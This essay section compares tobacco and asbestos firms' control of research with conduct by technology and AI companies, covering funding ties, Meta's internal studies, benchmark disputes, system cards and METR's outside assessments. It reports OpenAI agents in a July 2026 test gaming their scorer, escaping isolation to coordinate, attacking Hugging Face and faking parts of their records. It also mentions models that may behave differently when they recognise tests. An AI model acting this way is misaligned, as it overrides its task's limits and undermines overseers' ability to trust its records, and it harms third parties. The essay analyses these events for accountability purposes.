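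Readers needn't discount both sides' claims equally, because one side may control more of the evidence. A manufacturer often controls the product, the workers' records and the unpublished studies, while a charity may have only published papers that anyone can read. A plaintiffs' lawyer who holds the only copies of clients' medical files has more control than such a charity, so readers should discount the lawyer's claims almost as much as the manufacturer's.

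A warning may be true even when readers have reason to discount it. A reader who dismissed Selikoff's evidence because he testified for injured workers would still have needed to look at the Belfast study, which agreed with it.

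## Company funding and control of research on social media and AI

In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked for conduct by large technology companies that resembled what historians had documented about the tobacco industry. They compared the two under four headings: improving their public image, influencing universities' events and decisions, influencing what individual scientists study, and finding sympathetic academics. Like the lists of tactics discussed earlier, their comparison includes no industries with harmless products.

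They also searched the CVs of 135 computer science professors who worked on AI at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for funding from 14 technology companies. They could determine how 83 were funded, and 48 of those (58 per cent) had received a grant, fellowship or similar award. The share of all 135 could be anywhere from 36 to 74 per cent, depending on how many of the other 52 had received one. Among the smaller group who worked on AI ethics, 32 of 33 had some financial tie when internships and joint appointments were included.

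Ties like these are easy to acquire in computer science, where students often spend a summer at Google or Microsoft. The count gives equal weight to an old student fellowship and a large current grant. Most AI professors also build systems rather than judge their safety, so a company that pays for a better translation program gets no assurance of safety from the result. The comparison with tobacco fits the ethics researchers better, because companies' conduct is part of their subject.

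Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, checked whether 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 acknowledged company funding. The share with company funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of those with public or charitable funding and 2 per cent of those with no recorded funder.

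These figures probably understate the companies' role in the field, since employees who write a paper have no grant from their employer to acknowledge. The study also left out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the database did not cover it. However, "Big Tech" in the title is too narrow, because the study counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit. Citations measure attention, which company-funded papers may attract simply because companies pay for strong researchers and give them better computers. The study doesn't show that company-funded papers reached conclusions that suited the companies.

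### Ties in 295 social media papers

Social media research is a closer match for the tobacco case, because much of it is about whether the product harms people. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period covered by the journal's disclosure rules (three to five years).

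| Tie to a company | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| An author was a company employee | 8% |
| The authors declared a tie as a competing interest | 13% |
| A tie was visible somewhere in the paper | 20% |
| Public records showed a disclosable tie | 49% |

A reader who checked each paper carefully would have noticed fewer than half of the ties. In 227 papers the authors declared no competing interests, but 42 per cent of these papers had a disclosable tie. The most common kind was past collaboration. A scientist who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher may not consider that a competing interest in a study of Facebook, but authors failed to disclose funding and employment at similar rates.

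Only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had a disclosable tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each author had received support from or collaborated with each company. The top 10 per cent of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the total. If the years had been split equally among the authors with ties, the top 10 per cent would have accounted for about 48 per cent. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie.

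Researchers with these ties often judge other scientists' work. Of 80 academics who had edited papers in the set, 34 per cent had ties. They handled 35 per cent of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published papers disclosed the editor's ties. In 11 per cent of the papers they handled, an author was a current or recent co-author of the editor, compared with none of the papers handled by editors without ties.

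About 30 per cent of the reviewers who let the journals name them also had ties. From this, the researchers estimate that about 80 per cent of the papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. This estimate is much less certain than the 49 per cent figure, because the researchers assumed that anonymous reviewers resemble the few named ones. But the search also missed many ties. When the researchers checked public records against the editors' CVs, the records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

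Industry ties also varied by topic. Papers on why people share misinformation had more ties than expected, while papers on how platforms behave had few. Many of the misinformation papers were experiments in which volunteers saw false headlines and decided whether to share them. Such experiments can reveal users' mistakes but provide little evidence about what an algorithm shows them. This pattern resembles the TIRC's preference for research on heredity and hormones over research on smoke. However, papers on mental health had about an average number of ties, although a company worried about lawsuits would have the most reason to steer research on that topic.

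The skew could come from industrial selection, if companies backed scientists who already studied users' behaviour, or from scientists changing their topics to attract money. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations or show whether companies sought out prominent scientists or helped to make them prominent. The researchers did not compare findings within a topic, so the study has no counterpart to Barnes and Bero's result on passive smoking. Outsiders can't check how each author was classified, because the researchers withheld the data to avoid identifying people.

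In its *TTP Report*, Campaign for Accountability, a group critical of technology companies, complains that Meta paid for research on subjects such as Instagram's fitness communities and women entrepreneurs. Such projects, like most of those the TIRC funded, could hardly have found that the product harmed teenagers. That would be a warning sign if Meta cited them as evidence of safety, rather than just as examples of research it had paid for.

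### Control of the data

Researchers could study smoking without the cigarette companies' help, and Selikoff used union records to study asbestos workers without their employers' help. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, the 2025 paper that Bak-Coleman also led, explains that scientists who study technology are in a weaker position because the companies that regulators might restrict also generate and control the data needed to decide whether restrictions are justified. These companies know what each user saw and why, and only they can change the ranking of posts for millions of people and measure the result.

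A platform can also change its ranking during a study, whereas a cigarette smoked in 1950 was much like one smoked the next year. Around the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics on several experiments, in which the academics had what the project's outside observer, Michael Wagner, called "independence by permission". One experiment replaced some users' normal feeds with a list of the newest posts. In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its normal feed during the experiment to reduce misinformation. The academics had therefore compared the newest-first list with a version of the algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual. Meta had announced its emergency measures at the time, but a reader of the paper could easily have missed their importance.

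Companies don't control all research on their platforms. Researchers can pay people to leave Facebook for a few weeks and compare them with people who stay. In 2025 another group used a browser extension to reorder posts on X without the company's help. European law now also lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms. But these methods don't reveal which experiments a company has already run or what it found.

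### Project Mercury and the lawyers

In 2020, Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happens when people stop using Facebook. People who gave it up for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents that school districts quoted in a lawsuit. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, U.S. court filings allege* (2025) reports the districts' claim that Meta ended the project and blamed the result on hostile media coverage. Staff privately told Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, that the finding was valid. One employee worried that if Meta kept quiet, it would resemble tobacco companies "doing research and knowing cigs were bad".

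Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. He said the full record would show that Meta had listened to parents and made real changes to protect teenagers. Jacobs reports in *Meta shut down an internal study* that Meta also accused the plaintiffs of taking documents out of context.

The objection to the method has some merit, because people know whether they have given up Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may say that they do. But Meta could have published the result with that warning. Independent economists had published a larger experiment in early 2020, in which people left Facebook for four weeks, and it also found a small improvement in well-being. Meta's study would therefore have added to existing evidence, as the second Saranac experiment would have.

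The school districts also say that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The reported finding was about people who stopped using Facebook, not teenage girls in particular, so it doesn't flatly contradict Meta's answer, though a fuller answer would have mentioned the study.

In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold certain messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about teenagers. She applied the fraud exception, which was also at issue in the Georgia-Pacific case. Meta said that the messages were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings.

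Judges continued to question Meta's claims of attorney-client privilege in 2026. A California judge criticized the standard that Meta's in-house lawyer had applied (Atkins (2026), in *Meta Atty 'Absolutely Wrong' On Client Privilege, Judge Warns*). In September a federal judge ordered Meta to review its privilege claims for 300 documents again. The plaintiffs had complained of a culture of abuse and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv" (Atkins (2026), in *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*). The hats may have been a joke, but they suggest that employees were very familiar with the label.

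More Meta documents became public on 23 October. According to Atkins (2026), in *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, they show that Meta rebuffed employees' efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health. In September 2021, after leaks of internal research, Mark Zuckerberg asked his senior managers whether Meta should stop studying mental health harms (Hughes and Swift, 2026, *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*).

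Meta did carry out such research. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* describes a catalogue of 31 internal studies made public by whistleblowers or lawsuits. The site belongs to the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, one of Meta's leading critics, so the selection is unlikely to favour the company. Even so, Meta's staff studied the disputed product directly, which the TIRC avoided doing with cigarettes for years.

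### The notes about Jonathan Haidt

Haidt argues that smartphones and social media have helped cause a rise in anxiety and depression among teenagers. In March 2023, a year before he published *The Anxious Generation*, Meta held internal meetings where people discussed how to weaken his influence, according to notes from the meetings. *Meta Considered a 'Whisper Campaign' to Discredit Its Biggest Critic* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes a suggestion to "turn other academics against Haidt". Those at the meetings expected his research to feature in lawsuits against the company.

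According to a note from 8 March, Curtiss Cobb, then Meta's vice president of research, aimed to get "the academic community to disavow Haidt". The note continues, "Can't co-opt them, so how do we enrage them", and the stated purpose was to make the media see Haidt as not credible. Slashdot's *Meta Discussed 'Whisper Strategy' to Discredit Social Media Critic Jonathan Haidt* (2026), which reprints a Guardian report, includes a further line calling for "a below-the-line campaign" instead of a loud one.

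The plan was to provoke academics into damaging Haidt's reputation while hiding Meta's involvement. By the standard used for the attacks on Selikoff, that targets the scientist as well as his work. The notes also mention strong methodologists, and asking a statistician to check Haidt's work would have been fair.

It is unclear whether Meta did any of this. UA.News' *Meta discussed a way to turn academics against psychologist Haidt* reports The Verge's view that the notes, which are full of typos and abbreviations, may be early ideas rather than an approved plan. Meta did not immediately comment to The Verge and did not answer Dellinger's request for comment.

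One note contains a proposal to get "Gellman" to write a "take-down piece". This is probably Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician who has criticised Haidt's research. Gelman called the revelation "absolutely horrible" and said that nobody at Meta had ever contacted him about Haidt. After a British newspaper article linked psychologist Candice Odgers's criticism of Haidt to the notes, she denied that Meta had ever approached her to shape her public statements. In *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, Heer (2026) found no direct reference to Odgers in the notes.

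The researcher danah boyd objects that many scholars who disagree with Haidt knew nothing of Meta's discussions. In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* (2026), she says that people have repeatedly accused her of working for companies when her findings were politically inconvenient. The notes support these scholars, since whoever wrote "can't co-opt them" did not think academics could be bought. The notes are good evidence of what some Meta employees wanted, but not of whether Haidt is right about teenagers.

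Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, drew a broader conclusion in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (2026). She accused Meta of copying lawyers into risky correspondence so that it could claim legal privilege. O'Connor co-wrote both of Bak-Coleman's papers and helped develop the propaganda model described earlier, so she had already compared tech to tobacco before these documents appeared. The documents strengthen the comparison where they show an attempt to control the scientific debate in secret. They do not show that social media is as dangerous as cigarettes, and scientists disagree about its effects on mental health far more than they disagreed about smoking by 1964.

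### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025 *Wired* reported that, according to four people close to OpenAI, the company had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to jobs and the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left in the previous months. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company.

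After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he said it was not only a research institution and should also build solutions to the problems it studied, because it put the technology into the world. A spokesman told *Wired* that the company had hired its first chief economist in 2024 and had widened the team's work since then. He said the team's analysis was rigorous and covered possible disruption as well as benefits.

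The two accounts are compatible, because a team can grow while its managers become more cautious about bad news. OpenAI had published unwelcome results before, including a 2023 estimate by its researchers and an outside co-author that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 per cent of American workers. The best evidence of a change would be a finished study that managers blocked because of its conclusion, like DeNoble's withdrawn paper on nicotine. The *Wired* report relied mostly on unnamed sources and did not present such a study, so it is weaker evidence than the papers on Project Mercury.

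Economists outside OpenAI can measure employment without the company's help, but they can't see how millions of people use ChatGPT at work unless OpenAI shares its records. OpenAI can also decide which analyses of those records to release.

### FrontierMath

Companies also pay for the tests used to compare AI models. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems written by specialists. No model had solved more than about 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent. The same day, Epoch revised its paper on the test to thank OpenAI for its support.

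OpenAI had paid for Epoch's mathematics problems and could see most of them with their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the o3 launch, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors earlier. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

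Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. But a verbal promise is hard to check, and a company that has the answers could gain from them without training on them, for example by choosing the version of a model that did best. Epoch said it was preparing a separate set whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10 per cent. The public version used less computing power than the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch used a newer set of problems, so this result does not prove that OpenAI's earlier score was false. But the difference shows why a buyer shouldn't treat a developer's announced score as a measurement of the product on sale.

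### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranked AI models by public vote. A visitor typed a question, read answers from two unnamed models and chose the better one. The site converted the votes into ratings like those used in chess, and developers advertised their models' rankings.

In April 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies had an unfair advantage on LMArena, which let developers test models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4. This is biased production as Weatherall and colleagues describe it, though the scores were used to show that a model was good, not that it was safe.

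Testing many versions raises the best score even if all of them are equally good. Suppose 27 equally good versions are tested and chance typically moves each rating about 10 points up or down. The highest rating will then be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead is a small advantage, corresponding to about 53 per cent of votes, but leading models were often only a few points apart. When Singh's team submitted two identical copies of one model, they received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069.

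Private testing also gave companies more examples of what voters liked. The study estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models that anyone could download received about 30 per cent between them.

LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It had announced its policy on private testing in 2024, and any developer could use it. It argued that companies normally release their best version, and that new votes after the release would correct a lucky score. New votes would fix much of the problem in the example above if the site ranks the same model that the company releases and collects enough of them. They would not fix the unequal access to data that the paper also complained about. Many of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a smaller AI company that competes on the leaderboard and had itself tested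 models there privately.

Meta's conduct that month was a worse problem than chance. It advertised a high rating for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had adapted for conversation, and that version briefly ranked second. The version people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta had labelled the first version experimental, but LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Outsiders discovered the discrepancy within days because Meta had released the second version and anyone could compare the two.

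## Testing the safety assurances of AI developers

Anyone could download Llama 4 Maverick and find that it ranked lower than the version Meta had advertised. Outsiders can't check so easily whether a model might cause a catastrophe. Most of what they know comes from the developer's system card, which describes a new model and the results of its safety tests.

### The "low" rating for Claude Opus 5.5

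Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The rating came from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which argued for it in eight steps. The report claimed, among other things, that Anthropic's models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also listed ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believed and behaving differently in them.

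Anthropic chose most of the tests itself. In its main alignment test, an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios, Opus 5.5 scored better than any earlier model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports this score directly after naming the outside groups that tested the model, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. But METR (2026) did not try to assess the model's alignment. It had ten business days of access and used five tasks to judge whether Opus 5.5 could greatly speed up AI research. A reader of the announcement could easily think that METR had tested alignment too.

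METR drafted its own summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. This gave Anthropic more control than a right to remove trade secrets would have. However, METR disclosed the arrangement at the top of its summary, whereas readers of Vorwald's 1951 asbestos paper had no way of knowing that his sponsors had approved it.

The card reports that, without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested, and that it did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. So Anthropic does revise its assurance in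 response to bad news, which the Tobacco Institute did not do after 1964. But neither rating is a number, so readers can't tell how much Anthropic's estimate changed.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, made a more specific complaint about an earlier card. It argued that the card's reassurance went beyond its evidence in places, because the model might have known it was being tested and other AI models had judged its behaviour. A conclusion that goes beyond its evidence is a moderate warning sign, but the post did not claim that any of these faults showed the model to be unsafe.

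### METR's findings on AI research at Anthropic

The second assurance in the Opus 5.5 card was that Anthropic's internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's development work. A company whose models speed up the making of better models might have less time to notice a problem. In May 2026, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that it did not adequately support the company's claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low.

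Six weeks after the Opus 5.5 card, METR published a much deeper study of the question. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its main results at length. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

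The two documents are closer than they seem. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and if AI accounted for 60 per cent of that, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.5 times the old rate, which is less than a doubling. But METR said that its interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's next system card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the "low" misalignment rating but disputed the company's decision about the research threshold.

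Outsiders can't settle this from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, and a company with a safe product would have it too. But the redacted evidence also bears on whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold it set for itself and revised in August.

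METR had kept the right to say that the company had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. A sponsor's veto normally works because readers don't know that anything is missing. METR's readers do know, although they still can't inspect the evidence. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress should subpoena the redacted material.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. METR's study, which involved about 15 staff interviews and a wide range of internal data, gives some idea of what such evaluators could see. The study probably began before the promise, because Cotra said her colleagues had worked on it for the last few months. It was also a single assessment, whereas an evaluator who stayed could follow a problem from when it first appeared instead of asking about it afterwards.

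### The Hugging Face reports

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software. Agents are models that carry out long tasks using computer tools. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

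On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages of their own the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's documents are largely admissions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that its models had acted against the goals of their assigned tasks and gained access to other companies' systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI traced the behaviour to May and blamed alignment as well as security (CyberScoop's *OpenAI*). The company could hardly have hidden the whole affair, because Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Still, it could have described the attack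 as a security lapse and said nothing about its models' aims.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the outside investigation. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July and agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models were involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they had hidden their actions or worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour.

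The investigators agreed not to examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Readers would have learned more about OpenAI's future models from the answers than from the history of one attack. The independent investigation also left out OpenAI's safeguards, so it did not cover the company's most reassuring claim, that the guardrails it uses in its products would have identified the attack as unsafe. OpenAI made that claim in its own report, but METR had not seen the report before publication and did not check its claims.

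OpenAI supplied the data, so the investigators had to guard against selective sharing. On their first visit, OpenAI gave them about 285 agent transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300. If OpenAI had shared only convenient transcripts, many messages on the agents' message board would have had no matching transcript. The investigators therefore took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

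Some of the evidence was still hard to check. The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. They relied on another OpenAI model to read most of the transcripts, and found that it made errors. The agents had also faked small parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

OpenAI did not pay METR, although the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

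The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They said this had affected their judgment calls during drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions. METR needs further invitations much as McDonald's team at McGill needed further grants. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI's terms and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that the US agency investigating air crashes has.

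METR has accepted different terms for different projects. In June, for example, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement (METR 2026).

| METR's work in 2026 | Company's power over the text | What METR or the company reported |
|---|---|---|
| June, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it | More detected cheating than any public model METR had tested in the same setup |
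| August, Hugging Face attack | OpenAI could redact non-public information | About 700 agents took part |
| September, Opus 5.5 | Anthropic could review and edit it | Findings consistent with Anthropic's conclusion on AI research, according to Anthropic |
| November, research at Anthropic | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Progress at about twice the earlier rate |

METR published findings that were awkward for the companies in three of the four cases, so the companies' powers over the text did not keep such findings out of print the way the Saranac sponsors' powers did. But the table can't show whether a company has ever blocked an entire report, because outsiders see only the reports that were published.

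### Former employees and non-profits

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or disclose the agreement. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign even though he thought it would cost him most of his family's wealth.

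Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers to take equity back. He may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. That summer Anthropic admitted that it had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

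Outsiders cannot interpret silence when an agreement of this kind is secret. Few former OpenAI employees criticised the company's safety work before May 2024, and some of them may have been protecting their savings. An outsider at the time might have found their silence mildly reassuring. The agreement is a fairly serious warning sign because it threatened people's money and hid information, but OpenAI gave it up within days of its exposure, whereas Philip Morris did not release DeNoble from his confidentiality agreement for ten years.

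In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. It issued the subpoenas as part of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of its founders, was trying to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small advocacy group, said that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home. OpenAI requested his private messages about SB 53, a California bill on AI safety that the company had tried to influence. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that OpenAI had asked him for a list of every journalist and congressional office his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

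OpenAI's Jason Kwon answered that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that the company wanted to know who was funding its opponents. Calvin said that Musk was not funding Encode. The question about money was fair, as was Johnson & Johnson's question about who was paying three doctors' legal costs. But OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without asking for messages about a state bill or the names of journalists. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas did not look good and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

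### Campaign money

Some of the money behind campaigns against AI regulation comes from people who run AI companies rather than from the companies themselves. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. OpenAI was not among the announced donors, so critics shouldn't treat the committee's advertisements as the company's own conduct. But Brockman's position makes the gift relevant to judging what OpenAI's leaders want.

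The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Its leaders argued against laws like his on policy grounds, saying they would create a patchwork of state rules and help China overtake the United States. Advertisements from the same network attacked Bores over his earlier job at the software company Palantir and the company's work for the immigration authorities, which had no bearing on the merits of his bill. Joe Lonsdale, a founder of Palantir, backed the committee.

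Build American AI, a sister organisation, announced a $10 million advertising campaign in November 2025 for a single national set of rules. Unlike the committee, it doesn't have to name its donors, so viewers can't tell who funds its advertisements.

Some companies do spend their own money on elections. Meta has funded political committees that support candidates friendly to the AI industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Nearly every large industry, including those with safe products, tries to influence elections, so this spending is weak evidence that a company's safety assurances are false. It is better evidence of which rules each donor expects to gain from.

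### Waiting for evidence

Opponents of new AI rules often say that lawmakers should wait for better evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that policy should rest on evidence but objects to requiring strong evidence before acting at all. Researchers study some risks more than others, partly because familiar harms are easier to measure than new ones and partly because companies control much of the data and fund many of the people who might study it. Lawmakers who wait for this research to prove that something is dangerous may wait a long time even if it is. Casper and colleagues compare this delay to those that tobacco and fossil fuel companies obtained by asking for more research.

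They conclude that the first rules should produce evidence. Governments could require developers to report serious incidents, document their risk assessments, admit independent assessors and protect whistleblowers. These rules make sense both to people who think AI is safe and to people who don't, because each group should expect the evidence to support its view.

The case for waiting is strongest when rules would restrict what companies may build. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give people false confidence. A law that targets the wrong feature of a fast-changing technology may be hard to correct. In *AI as Normal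 Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too speculative to guide policy. They prefer measures that help society cope with many kinds of failure, and warn that restricting who can build advanced AI would concentrate power.

The tobacco comparison is weaker here because cigarette companies were still asking for more proof in 1964, when the proof already existed, whereas as of 2026 nobody has shown that AI will cause a catastrophe. The test for people who point this out is whether they also support efforts to learn if it will. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, and it does not depend on any forecast being right. That same year, supporters of a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation asked Congress to pass one, which would have blocked many state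 laws of this kind. The Senate removed the freeze from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents in which agents misbehave, and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation.

### Differences from tobacco and asbestos

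The highest-ranked warning sign, informed staff privately contradicting the public claim, is hard to apply to companies that publicly warn of the danger themselves. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No cigarette executive of the 1950s warned that his industry might kill millions of people. A leaked email in which an Anthropic scientist worried about catastrophe would mostly repeat what the company's chief executive has already said.

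A company's private views could still contradict its public assurances about a specific model. A general warning about future AI doesn't support an assurance about today's model, and staff might agree with the warning but doubt the assurance. The most damaging leak would be a private assessment that put Opus 5.5's risk well above "low", but nobody has published one. The Meta documents and the complaints of OpenAI's economists concern other kinds of harm, but they show that AI companies can also be reluctant to publish bad news.

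AI companies have also let outsiders look for risks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Several developers have paused work over safety concerns. A pause is better evidence of sincerity than a statement, because the company loses time against its rivals. Reynolds, by contrast, stopped research into harm when it closed the Mouse House.

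Disclosure was also faster in the AI case. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face appeared 44 days after the attack ended, while the Simpson letters took more than 40 years to come out. Much of the evidence about AI systems is a digital record, which investigators can read within days instead of waiting for a disease to develop.

The largest difference from the tobacco and asbestos cases is that an AI catastrophe hasn't happened. Doll and Hill could count patients with lung cancer, but there are no AI catastrophes to compare across exposed and unexposed populations. A decade without one would also barely help anyone choose between competing risk estimates. If one expert puts the chance at 1 per cent a year and another at 0.1 per cent, ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of about 90 per cent on the first estimate and 99 per cent on the second, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

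Evidence therefore has to come from smaller events and from tests. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents would cooperate to break into a real company's systems, but it did not show that they would do something catastrophic. This uncertainty is a reason to be slower to accuse a developer of lying, because a "low" rating may be honest even if other honest people reject it. It also makes the public rely more on the developer's own reasoning than smokers relied on tobacco companies' reasoning after 1964, when smokers could read an independent verdict.

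### Who gains from alarm

Critics of the AI companies reply that alarm can be profitable. Telling investors that a product might become powerful enough to threaten humanity also tells them that it is very powerful. Expensive safety rules might burden small competitors more than large ones. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that suited it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that it had supported an exemption from SB 53 for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

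The exemption is hard to reconcile with a plan to crush start-ups, although it would not protect Anthropic's larger rivals. The theory fits OpenAI's record even less well, because the company opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Altman did not invent his warning about AI to sell ChatGPT, though he may have found it useful later. He wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

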